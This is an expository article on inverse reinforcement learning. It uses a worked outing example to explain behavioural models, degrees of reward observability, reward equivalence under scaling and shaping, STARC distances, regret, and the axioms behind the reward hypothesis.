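# Inverse reinforcement learning when the reward is fully observable, partly observable or unknown

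## Rewards, behaviour and three degrees of access to the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that infers the objective of an agent, such as a driver, a shopper, an animal or a robot, from its behaviour. The objective is represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the agent might do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes reinforcement learning as a map from rewards to behaviour, and inverse reinforcement learning as the inverse of that map. How well this inference works depends on how the agent turns reward into action, and on how much of the reward the agent and the observer can each see.

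### States, rewards and returns

Most work in the field models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, and the dynamics, which are the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state s'. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to taking action a in state s and arriving in state s'. The discount gamma, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts relative to the same reward one step earlier. The return of a sequence of states and actions is the discounted sum of its rewards, which is the first reward, plus gamma times the second, plus gamma squared times the third, and so on. A policy is a rule that specifies the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state.

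For example, a person with a free afternoon can go to a café, a museum or a park before going home. Entering the café gives a reward of 1, entering the museum 0.5 and entering the park 0. Arriving home from the park gives a reward of 2, because she comes back refreshed, while arriving home from the café or museum gives 0. The episode ends when she gets home, and the discount factor gamma is 0.9.

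| Outing | Reward on entering | Reward on reaching home | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |
| Museum | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5 |
| Park | 0 | 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

The park gives the lowest immediate reward of the three places but the highest total discounted reward. If gamma were below 0.5, the discounted reward at home would be less than 1, and the café would have the highest total instead.

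The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. At the start of the afternoon, the three values are the three returns, 1, 0.5 and 1.8.

Authors differ on what a reward may depend on. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) list rewards that depend on the state alone, on the state and action, or on the state, action and next state. Skalse and Abate (2024) use the last and most general form in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that averaging over the next state loses nothing for any one set of dynamics, but the averaged reward is equivalent to the original only under those dynamics. Suppose a passenger receives a reward of 2 for reaching home from the park and 0 for staying there, and the bus always takes her home. If a strike then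 stops the bus half the time, the reward for reaching home is still 2, but the average reward for the action "go home" drops from 2 to 1.

### The inverse problem and its uses

The demonstrator is the party who acts, and the observer is the person or algorithm that watches and infers the reward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the problem in a three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). The uses he had in mind included computational models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard to write down. Two years later Andrew Ng and Russell gave the problem its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, described the set of all reward functions under which it would be, and derived three algorithms for choosing one. Two of the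 algorithms need the demonstrator's entire policy, while the other needs only a finite set of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions), which is more realistic. Many reward functions fit the behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the others.

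Economists had been working on much the same problem since at least the 1980s, under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace how the two fields began independently and arrived at similar mathematics. Inverse reinforcement learning also resembles the economists' idea of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that work on eliciting preferences typically looks at single choices, whereas inverse reinforcement learning deals with decisions that have consequences over many steps.

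Definitions of the goal of inverse reinforcement learning vary. Arora and Doshi ask for the reward function that best explains the demonstrator's policy or trajectories, while Skalse and Abate ask for one that is as similar as possible, in some relevant sense, to the true reward function. A reward can meet the first standard perfectly and fail the second, as the all-zero reward does for optimal behaviour. The first standard is enough for someone who wants a robot to copy a skill, because a reward that differs from the true one is acceptable if the robot performs well. Someone who wants to know what a person prefers needs the second, and Skalse and Abate are mainly concerned with this use.

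One practical motive for inverse reinforcement learning is that rewards are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a motorway. A designer might give +1 to any action that reduces the speed difference between two cars and −1 to any action that increases it, but this rule ignores the gap to the car behind. The designer then has to add more terms and tune each against the rest. Recordings of competent drivers already exist, and a reward can be inferred from them instead. In a well-known early application, researchers recovered an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and used the resulting reward to train a helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

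Another motive for inverse reinforcement learning is transfer to new circumstances. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts it with behaviour cloning, which learns to reproduce the expert's actions directly, such as an expert's routes through a city. A copied policy is of little use when circumstances change. If the park closes, a machine that has learned only "go to the park" has no alternative, while one that has learned the rewards will pick the café. Russell's original argument was similarly that a reward function transfers better than a policy. The argument holds if the observer has found the right reward function, but behaviour in one environment seldom identifies it uniquely.

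Economists similarly estimate preferences to predict how people would respond to policies that no government has tried. Rawat and Rust cite a model of the Danish car market. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax had varied so little that there was no record of how people behave under a lower one. The modellers estimated car owners' preferences from their choices under the existing tax, then computed what the owners would do under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could raise welfare for most citizens, bring in more revenue and cut emissions. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved overall route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

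*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* objects that inverse reinforcement learning assumes a person acts to maximise reward directly, even when acting is a poor way to communicate what she wants. For example, asking for coffee every morning at eight is much easier than making it at eight for several days so that a machine can learn the preference. The objection is fair when the demonstrator is willing and able to say what she wants, but it has less force for the animals, past drivers and car buyers in the examples above.

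### Three models of how reward becomes behaviour

An observer who sees someone walk to the park can infer nothing about her rewards without a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how rewards produce actions. Skalse and Abate treat three such models as standard because most published algorithms use one of them.

Under the optimal model, the demonstrator takes only actions of the highest value. In the outing example, she goes to the park every time. If two places tied for the highest value, she could choose between them with any probabilities. A visit to the museum has probability zero under this model, so an observer who assumes optimality must reject the returns 1, 0.5 and 1.8 after seeing a single one.

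A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes better choices more often, without making them always. The probability of action a in state s is

P(a in s) = exp(beta × Q(s, a)) / sum over all actions a' of exp(beta × Q(s, a')),

where beta sets how sharply she distinguishes good from bad. With beta at 1 she goes to the park on about 58 percent of afternoons, to the café on 26 percent and to the museum on 16 percent. With beta at 5 the park takes 98 percent. At zero she picks at random, and as beta grows without limit she approaches optimality. Ramachandran and Amir brought this rule into the field in 2007 in a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior probability for each reward function and updates it with every observed action. An occasional museum visit then counts as weak evidence and does not overturn everything.

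There is an oddity in the formula. The Q in it assumes perfect play after the present step, so a Boltzmann-rational person chooses as though she were about to stop making mistakes. The maximum causal entropy model removes the inconsistency. Here the demonstrator maximises expected discounted reward plus a bonus, alpha times the entropy of her policy at each step. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities: it is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The best policy under this objective again has an exponential form,

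P(a in s) proportional to exp(Qsoft(s, a) / alpha),

but with a "soft" value in place of Q. To compute Qsoft, one replaces the value of the best next action with alpha × log(sum over next actions a' of exp(Qsoft(s', a') / alpha)), which credits a state for the number of good options open there as well as for the best of them.

In the outing as described, each place offers only one action, going home, and the two models give identical probabilities when beta equals 1/alpha. Now suppose the park had two ways home, each with a reward of 2. The Boltzmann-rational walker would still choose the park 58 percent of the time, because the best continuation has the same value as before. With alpha at 1, the maximum causal entropy model raises the park's share to 72 percent. Skalse and Abate defend the entropy term as a rough picture of bounded rationality. Their example is a traveller who takes a direct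 train over a slightly faster route with connections, because the faster route is better only if nothing goes wrong.

Economists explain the same spread of choices differently. Their agent always does what is best for her, but the value of each option includes a random shock that she sees and the observer doesn't. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if these shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with unit scale and mean zero, the economists' model predicts the same choice probabilities as the maximum causal entropy model with alpha at 1. No amount of data on states and actions could then tell the two models apart. So when the walker turns up at the museum, the visit might be a mistake, a taste for variety, or a good decision on a day when a friend happened to be there. The mathematics is the same in all three cases, but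 one would describe her preference differently in each.

As Skalse and Abate acknowledge, none of the three models is a serious theory of human psychology. Each assumes some form of optimal behaviour, with or without noise, and real human data differ observably from data generated on those assumptions.

### Who has access, and to what

All three models compute behaviour from the true reward function, as though the demonstrator knew it, but often she does not. The phrase "the reward is observable" obscures this because it does not specify who has access to the reward (the observer or the demonstrator) or what they have access to (the whole function or individual reward values).

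An observer with access to the whole function knows R(s, a, s') for every transition, including those nobody has made, while an observer with access only to individual rewards learns the reward for each step as it is taken. A friend who has the whole function for the outing can work out 1, 0.5 and 1.8 without watching anybody. A friend who sees only individual rewards, and who watches someone go to the park every week, records a 0 and then a 2 each time and learns nothing about the café. Individual rewards reveal the whole function only if someone eventually makes every transition. An agent in ordinary reinforcement learning also receives a reward after each action from a function that it may not know.

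For either party, the reward is fully observable when that party has the value of R for every possible transition. It is partly observable when the party has only some of those values, either because someone disclosed part of the function or because the party saw only some of the rewards. It is unknown when the party has no values of R. An observer in that last position sees only states and actions, and Kang identifies the missing rewards as what makes the problem "inverse".

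The table crosses the observer's access with the demonstrator's.

| | Demonstrator knows the whole function | Demonstrator only receives payments |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer knows the whole function** | A spectator watches a chess player; both know that a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. | A game designer who wrote the scoring rule watches a newcomer, who sees points only as they come. |
| **Observer sees payments, all or some** | A saleswoman knows her commission scheme; a colleague sees the commissions that the office happens to post. | A man new in town tries restaurants and rates some of them afterwards; a friend reads the ratings. |
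| **Observer sees neither** | A commuter knows what she wants from a route; a map service records only where she drove. | A viewer finds out by watching which films he enjoys; the streaming service sees only what he plays. |

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator knows the reward function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead studies a demonstrator that is still learning. At each step, the learner can use all past states, actions and rewards, while the observer sees only the states and actions. For example, a film viewer may sample one genre after another before settling on thrillers, and a service that assumes he already knows his taste would take him for someone who likes every genre. A demonstrator may not even observe the rewards, as when a saver picks a pension plan whose worth will show only decades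 later. It is then unclear whether her choices express a preference about the outcome at all.

In the top row, the observer already has the reward function and can use behaviour to infer other things. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers took the reward as given, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. They then used the players' choice of serve direction to estimate what the players believed about their chances.

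This division organises results from several literatures and is not a standard taxonomy. Work on partly observable rewards developed mostly separately from inverse reinforcement learning. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists several strands of it. In active reinforcement learning, for example, an agent can see any reward by accepting a penalty. Other researchers plan under explicit uncertainty about the reward function. In a monitored Markov decision process, a separate mechanism called the monitor determines whether the agent sees the reward for its latest step. The agent in these settings usually has no demonstrator to watch, so it must learn what is good from the rewards it sees for its own actions.

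### What partial observability of the reward does not mean

Partial observability of the reward is easily confused with partial observability of the *state*, which researchers have long studied. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent is uncertain what situation it is in. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) developed algorithms that infer rewards from experts in such settings. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) stresses that in a monitored process the agent may be unable to observe the reward. For example, someone who does not know whether the museum is open today faces a partly observable state, even if she knows precisely what a visit is worth to her. Once she is standing in the foyer for the first time, she knows where she is but may have no idea whether she will like it.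 The two conditions can occur together, and a person with an incomplete view of the situation may misjudge the reward of an outcome as a result.

Sparse rewards are different from unobserved rewards. In a task with sparse rewards, the reward is zero at nearly every step, and the agent sees each zero. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) marks a reward the agent cannot see with a special symbol to distinguish it from a zero. If entering the park gives a reward of 0, a person who sees that 0 has learned something about the park. If the reward is hidden, it could be 0, 2 or −10. Seeing other rewards regularly does not make up for the missing information. In one of the paper's examples, an agent on a grid sees an informative penalty at every step, but sees the value of the coins it collects only after it pushes a button. An agent that ranks the unseen coins by optimistic guesses takes the small coin because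 it is closer.

Partial identifiability is the condition in which even unlimited data leave several reward functions possible. It differs from observability, which concerns the kind of data available rather than what they can establish. An agent that never sees a reward and has nobody to watch is in what *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* calls a hopeless case: for any policy, some reward function consistent with everything the agent has seen makes that policy optimal. If the agent can watch a demonstrator whose behavioural model it knows, the case is no longer hopeless even without observed rewards, since her choices rule out many reward functions. Conversely, an observer who sees every reward a demonstrator receives still has no value for the museum's reward if she never goes there.

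## When two reward functions count as the same, and when one is worse

An observer who infers a reward function almost never recovers the exact values behind the behaviour, and often does not need them. Recovery can be judged by three standards. The strictest requires the inferred reward to equal the true one on every transition. A weaker standard requires the same policy ordering, meaning that both reward functions rank all policies alike by expected return. The weakest of the three requires only the same optimal policies. Equal functions give equal orderings, and equal orderings give the same optimal policies because those are the policies ranked highest, but neither implication holds in reverse.

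"All policies" includes policies that choose at random, so the ordering contains more than the ranking "park, café, museum". Suppose the walker in the outing example goes to the park with probability q and otherwise to the museum. Her expected return is 0.5 + 1.3q, which is higher than the café's return of 1 when q exceeds about 0.38. If the café's return were 1.5, the three outings would still rank in the same order, but q would have to exceed 0.77. The policy ordering therefore determines where the café's return lies between the lowest and highest returns, but not the zero point or unit of the scale. Joar Skalse (2025), in a doctoral thesis also titled *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compares this to utility theory, where two utility functions give the same preferences over lotteries exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus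 a constant. The comparison is loose because in many environments some lotteries over trajectories correspond to no policy.

How much an observer needs to know about the reward depends on the application. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call ambiguity harmless for an application if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. A machine that only has to plan the best afternoon can use any reward function with the right optimal policies. A friend who wants to know her second choice needs the ordering of policies. Someone who wants to weigh her enjoyment against a bus fare also needs the unit, which the ordering does not determine.

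### Three changes that preserve the ordering

Skalse and Abate prove that, for fixed dynamics and a fixed discount factor, two reward functions rank policies the same way exactly when they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Doubling the outing rewards gives returns of 2, 1 and 3.6 and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A negative multiplier would reverse the ranking.

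Potential shaping starts from a function F that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. The new reward is

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + gamma × F(s') − F(s).

Let F(park) = 2 and let F be 0 everywhere else. Entering the park now gives 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and going home from it gives 2 − 2 = 0. The park's return is still 1.8, and the other two outings are unchanged. Shaping moves her enjoyment from coming home refreshed to arriving at the park. She still ranks every plan for the afternoon the same way.

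This works for any F because the added terms cancel. Each arrival in a state adds its discounted potential, and the next departure subtracts the same amount, so only the first state's potential remains. With F(start) = 1, every return falls by 1, to 0, −0.5 and 0.8. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement by explaining that single steps around a loop can bring positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total by repeating the loop.

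*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that when episodes end, the final state must have potential zero. Suppose the walker could also go straight home, for a return of 0, and someone sets F(home) = 30. The direct route reaches home after one step and gains 27. The park route gets there a step later and gains 24.3, for a total of 26.1, so going straight home now has the higher return.

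Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 to guide a learning agent with extra rewards without changing what is best for it. They also showed that no other kind of added reward guarantees this when the environment is unknown. According to *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), they singled out the optimal value of each state as an especially good potential. In the outing, this potential gives F(start) = 1.8 and F(park) = 2. Each reward then measures how much worse her choice is than the best one available: 0 for the park, −0.8 for the café and −1.3 for the museum on the first step, and 0 for every trip home.

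Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for the different outcomes of an action while keeping their average, weighted by the transition probabilities, the same. In the outing, every action has only one possible outcome, so redistribution can change only the rewards for transitions that never happen. For example, the reward for setting off to the café and arriving at the museum could be a million without affecting any policy. During the bus strike, redistribution can also change the rewards for transitions that do happen. A reward of 2 for reaching home and 0 for staying is then equivalent to a reward of 1 either way. The two are no longer equivalent once the buses run normally.

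The proof that no other changes preserve the ordering relies on expected return being a weighted sum of the rewards. Each transition's weight is the discounted frequency with which the policy makes it. If two such sums rank every policy the same way, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Scaling accounts for the multiple and shaping for the constant. Skalse then counts dimensions to show that shaping and redistribution also cover every change that leaves all expected returns unchanged.

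### The same best policy with a different ordering

Swapping the rewards for entering the café and the museum makes the returns 0.5 for the café, 1 for the museum and 1.8 for the park. The park is still the best outing, so a machine planning with the swapped reward sends the walker there. If the park is shut, the machine picks the museum. Her true return is then 0.5, when the café would have given her 1, so the regret is 0.5. The swapped reward therefore meets the weakest standard but fails the one above it.

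There is a great deal of room between those two standards. Skalse and Abate show that a second reward function R2 has the same optimal policies as R1 exactly when some function V of states satisfies

average over s' of [R2(s, a, s') + gamma × V(s')] ≤ V(s),

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R1 and for no others. One can choose the new values V freely, and then make each inferior action fall short by any amount at all. In the outing, the café and museum could have returns of −100 and 1.79, in either order, as long as the park stays at 1.8.

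An intermediate standard would rule out only cases where one reward rises as the other falls, as when a chess program that maximises captured material wins pieces but loses games. Skalse, who developed the idea with Nikolaus Howe, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and David Krueger, calls two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises one and lowers the other. This standard is less useful than one might hope, because the thesis contains a proof that two reward functions meet it only when they order policies alike or when at least one of them gives every policy the same expected return.

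The outing example shows why the condition is so demanding. Suppose the café's return is changed from 1 to 1.1 and the other returns stay the same. A policy that goes to the park 40 percent of the time and otherwise to the museum has an expected return of 1.02 under both rewards. Switching from that policy to the café is therefore an improvement under the altered reward and a loss under the true one. The loss is only 0.02, but a standard that classifies rewards only as equivalent or not equivalent doesn't distinguish this error from one that causes a much larger loss.

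### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Numerical distance, the square root of the summed squared differences across transitions, is a poor measure of how wrong a reward function is. For the six transitions of the outing, the shaped reward is 2.69 away from the true one and the swapped reward is only 0.71 away, even though the shaped reward gets every comparison right and the swapped reward gets some of them backwards. Rewards with opposite rankings can also be close together if their values are tiny. Multiplying the outing rewards by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two reward functions less than 0.005 apart, although one ranks the park first and the other ranks it last.

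Numerical closeness still limits the possible loss of true return. If no single reward is wrong by more than e, a change of policy that looks like an improvement can lower the true return by at most 2e / (1 − gamma), according to a bound that Skalse derives in the thesis. With gamma at 0.9, this is 20e. The bound is informative when the errors are very small compared with the differences in return that matter, which they are not in the example of the tiny rewards.

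Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that testing a learned reward on held-out data covers only situations like those in the data, while an agent that optimises the reward will seek out others. Training a policy on the learned reward and scoring it by the true one takes a lot of computation, and a bad score could come from the reward or from the training. *STARC* proposes a family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison, that measure how far apart two rewards are after removing the differences that do not matter.

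The first step is to canonicalise, which means replacing each reward function with one representative of all those that differ from it by shaping and redistribution. One way to do this is to fix a reference policy, work out the expected return V(s) from each state under it, and compute

C(s, a) = average over s' of [R(s, a, s') + gamma × V(s') − V(s)].

Here V serves as the potential, and the averaging removes any redistribution. If the reference policy chooses among the three outings with equal probability, V(start) is the average return, 1.1, V(park) is 2 and the other values are 0. The first step now gives −0.1 for the café, −0.6 for the museum and 0.7 for the park, and all later steps give 0. These three numbers are the returns minus their average. The shaped reward gives the same numbers.

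The next step is to normalise this list of numbers by dividing it by its Euclidean length, which is the square root of 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.49, or about 0.93. This removes the unit and leaves −0.11, −0.65 and 0.75. The last step is to compare the two standardised rewards, for example by taking half the distance between them, which lies between 0 and 1. The swapped reward standardises to −0.65, −0.11 and 0.75, and half its distance from the true one is 0.38.

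| Reward function | Returns (café, museum, park) | Numerical distance | STARC distance | Regret of its best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped, with F(park) = 2 | 1, 0.5, 1.8 | 2.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubled | 2, 1, 3.6 | 2.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Café and museum swapped | 0.5, 1, 1.8 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0 |
| No reward for coming home refreshed | 1, 0.5, 0 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| All signs reversed | −1, −0.5, −1.8 | 4.58 | 1 | 1.3 |

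Numerical distance ranks the reward that omits the homecoming as a better match than the doubled reward, even though the best policy under the reward without the homecoming is to choose the café. The distances in the STARC column correctly rank the doubled reward as the better match.

### What the distance guarantees

Skalse and colleagues prove two properties of every STARC distance. Write J for the true expected return, and suppose the inferred reward ranks policy q at least as high as policy p. Soundness means that moving from p to q can never cost more than a fixed multiple of the distance:

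J(p) − J(q) ≤ U × (highest J − lowest J) × distance.

The constant U is the same for every pair of reward functions in the environment. The bracket is the range of true returns, 1.3 in the outing, so the bound limits the fraction of that range that one might lose. Completeness is the matching lower bound. For some pair of policies that the inferred reward ranks this way, the loss is at least the range times the distance times another positive constant. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small, and the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards order policies the same way.

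The worst case includes policies that are not optimal, which is why the swapped reward has a positive distance but no regret in the table. Suppose the walker currently goes to the park on 38 percent of afternoons and to the café on the rest, for a true expected return of 1.30. Under the swapped reward, this policy is worth 0.99 and going to the museum every time is worth 1. An algorithm that switches her to the museum and stops there makes a small improvement under the swapped reward but lowers her true expected return by 0.8. Training often stops before reaching the optimum, so a guarantee for optimal policies alone would miss such cases.

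Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors, so a fundamentally better measure of this kind is unlikely. The constants can still matter a good deal, because the theorems prove that they exist but not that they are small. Skalse and colleagues therefore tested how closely 223 candidate distances tracked regret, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The STARC distance built as above, with the uniformly random reference policy, had a correlation of 0.856 with regret. Measuring lengths by absolute values instead of squares raised it to 0.873.

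Two older distances did somewhat worse. Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed the first, EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC removes shaping and scale, and it correctly classified a reward with frequent feedback as a shaped version of a sparse one. The EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one also predicted how well a policy trained on the learned reward would perform, even in an unseen maze. In the later experiment, its correlation with regret was 0.778. EPIC ignores the dynamics and does not remove redistribution, so it counts a difference in the reward for an impossible transition as a real difference. The second distance, DARD, accounts for the dynamics and had a correlation of 0.782, but impossible transitions can also affect it.

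In large environments, researchers have to estimate the STARC distance from samples, and the estimates can be poor. Skalse and colleagues estimated distances from the true reward for a simulated robot arm, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. The estimate was 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, whose correct distance is 0, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite. The order is right, so such estimates can help someone choose among candidate rewards. They cannot show that any one candidate is safe to optimise, because even a reward equivalent to the true one was estimated to be far from it.

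### What makes an inferred reward suboptimal

An inferred reward function is suboptimal in a given environment if a policy that is optimal under it has positive regret, meaning a lower true expected return than the best available policy. The size of the shortfall is

regret = highest J(p) over all policies p − J(q),

where q is optimal under the inferred reward and J is the true expected return. If several policies are optimal under the inferred reward, the one with the lowest true return counts, since nothing in the inferred reward would steer an agent away from it. The all-zero reward is suboptimal for this reason: it permits the museum, so its regret is 1.3.

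Omitting the pleasure of coming home refreshed also gives a suboptimal reward, with a regret of 0.8. The swapped reward is suboptimal only when the park is shut. Large numerical errors need not make a reward suboptimal. A function that gives the park a return of 100 and everything else 0 contains almost no accurate information about her tastes, but still leads her to the best place. An inferred reward can also miss some optimal policies without being suboptimal. If she were indifferent between the park and the café, a reward that favoured the park alone would leave out one of her two best choices but cause no regret.

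Regret is in the units of the true reward, so doubling that reward doubles the regret. Dividing regret by the range of true returns makes it comparable across problems. For the missing homecoming, the regret is 0.8 and the range is 1.3, which gives 62 percent.

The definition concerns the inferred reward, so a demonstrator can act suboptimally without the inferred reward being suboptimal. The Boltzmann-rational walker sometimes visits the museum, which gives her less reward than the park, but an observer who knows how she errs may still infer a reward with zero regret. Conversely, the observer may infer a suboptimal reward even if she always chooses perfectly, because someone with no preferences might also always go to the park.

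## Reward fully observable: preference as the ordering the reward induces

An observer who knows the value of R for every transition has no reward left to infer. If the observer also knows the dynamics and the discount, they can calculate the expected return of any policy. Preference then has its simplest definition: a person prefers A to B when A has the higher expected return. In the outing example, she prefers the park to the café and the café to the museum. She also prefers an even chance of the park or the museum, with an expected return of 1.15, to a guaranteed visit to the café.

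### What behaviour can still add

Her behaviour can still reveal how often she errs, how patient she is and how she feels about risk. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows her rewards but neither beta nor gamma. The café and the museum give their rewards at once, so the discount does not affect the choice between them, and the ratio of café visits to museum visits is exp(beta × 0.5). If she goes to the café about 1.65 times as often, beta is 1. The ratio of park visits to café visits is exp(beta × (2 × gamma − 1)), so a ratio of about 2.2 gives a gamma of 0.9. An observer who did not know the rewards could not separate beta and gamma from them. For example, a gamma of 0.7 and a reward of 2.57 for coming home refreshed would produce the same visits. Researchers also use tasks with known rewards to learn a person's systematic biases before they infer rewards in other tasks.

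Suppose coming home from the park is worth 4 on sunny afternoons and 0 on rainy ones, and half of all afternoons are sunny. The park's expected return is still 0.5 × 3.6 = 1.8. If she now goes to the café every time, she may be making a mistake, or she may dislike risk. For example, someone who values an afternoon at the square root of its return values the uncertain park at 0.5 × √3.6 ≈ 0.95 and the café at 1. Under the definition above, her choice is an error in both cases, because expected return does not account for a dislike of risk.

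When the reward is known, behaviour adds no information about it. An observer who ignored the known reward and inferred one from the agent's actions could at best find the set of reward functions that produce those actions. If she always goes to the park, that set still includes the swapped reward under the optimal model. If the behavioural model is wrong, the set may not include the true reward.

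All this takes the definition for granted, and the definition rests on three premises:

1. The person's preferences form a complete and consistent ranking.
2. A reward function, summed over steps, can express that ranking.
3. The reward function that the observer sees is the one that expresses it.

If any of them is false, an observer can know R exactly and still be wrong about what she prefers.

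### Whether people have a complete ranking

A ranking is complete if it compares every pair of options. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people have preferential gaps, which are pairs of options where a person neither prefers one nor values the two equally. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A small payment would settle her choice if she were indifferent, but it might not if she has a preferential gap. A reward function cannot represent such a gap, because any two returns are either equal or one is higher. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about reward in general. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti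 in which people had incomplete preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that preference is a "thin" concept, since it orders options without giving the reasons for the order. People construct their preferences from values such as health, beauty and honesty. For example, two walkers might have identical rewards for outings, one because she likes the quiet of the park and the other because she likes the exercise. When a brass band starts playing there, their preferences diverge, and no one could have predicted this from the reward function alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against one another as far as she is willing to, and then acts on a ranking that may still be incomplete.

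The main defence of completeness is that gaps in a person's preferences make her exploitable. Suppose the walker cannot rank the park against the café, with or without a free slice of cake, but prefers the café with cake to the café without it. If she holds a voucher for the café with cake, she may trade it for the park, since she does not prefer what she gives up. She may then trade the park for the café without cake for the same reason, which leaves her with something strictly worse than she started with. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses a "money pump" of this kind to defend completeness, and then uses completeness to argue for the other usual axioms of rational preference.

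Elliott Thornley answers that she can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up the cake, she refuses the plain café. Gustafsson's argument relies on the principle that only the options still open should affect a choice, which rules this out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that the success of Thornley's rule counts against the principle. The rule does seem sensible, but it complicates describing her with a reward function. Two people who hold the same voucher may choose differently because of offers they refused earlier, so a policy that depends only on what they currently hold cannot describe them.

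Another defence concerns the psychological evidence that people are irrational. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) argue that a person's goals are distinct from what she does to pursue them, so biased behaviour does not show that her goals are incoherent. This is a good answer to evidence of mistakes, but it does not help with gaps, because someone with a gap need not be making a mistake.

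The disagreement matters less for small decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are typically willing to trade off their values within a single context, so a single scale can represent their preferences there. This probably holds for choosing an outing, but often not for choosing a career. A machine with a complete ranking of careers could steer someone towards one before she had formed any preference.

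### What a sum of rewards can express

Suppose she does have a complete ranking. The claim that a reward can always express it is the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward. It holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when this is true. They start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

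- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of a third option does not change which of them she prefers.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, as some mixture of park and museum is as good as the café.
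- Temporal gamma-indifference: putting the same step t in front of A and B multiplies the difference between them by a factor gamma(t) between 0 and 1.

The first four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved that they hold exactly when some utility function over whole histories represents the preferences by its expected value. That utility may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom lets it break down into rewards for single steps, so that

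u(t followed by h) = r(t) + gamma(t) × u(h)

for every step t and later history h. In the outing, the park is worth 0.8 more than the café. If a bus ride came before either, the difference would be 0.72, whatever the ride itself was worth. The axiom fails if the ride changes her tastes, for instance because she drinks coffee on the bus and no longer wants the café.

The theorem also treats the discount, which describes the agent's patience, as part of the preference. The discount may vary from step to step, and the usual constant gamma is a special case. An observer who knows R but not the discount therefore doesn't yet know the ordering. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) warns that a reward function fitted by inverse reinforcement learning may represent an agent poorly unless the agent's preferences are guaranteed to satisfy axioms of this kind.

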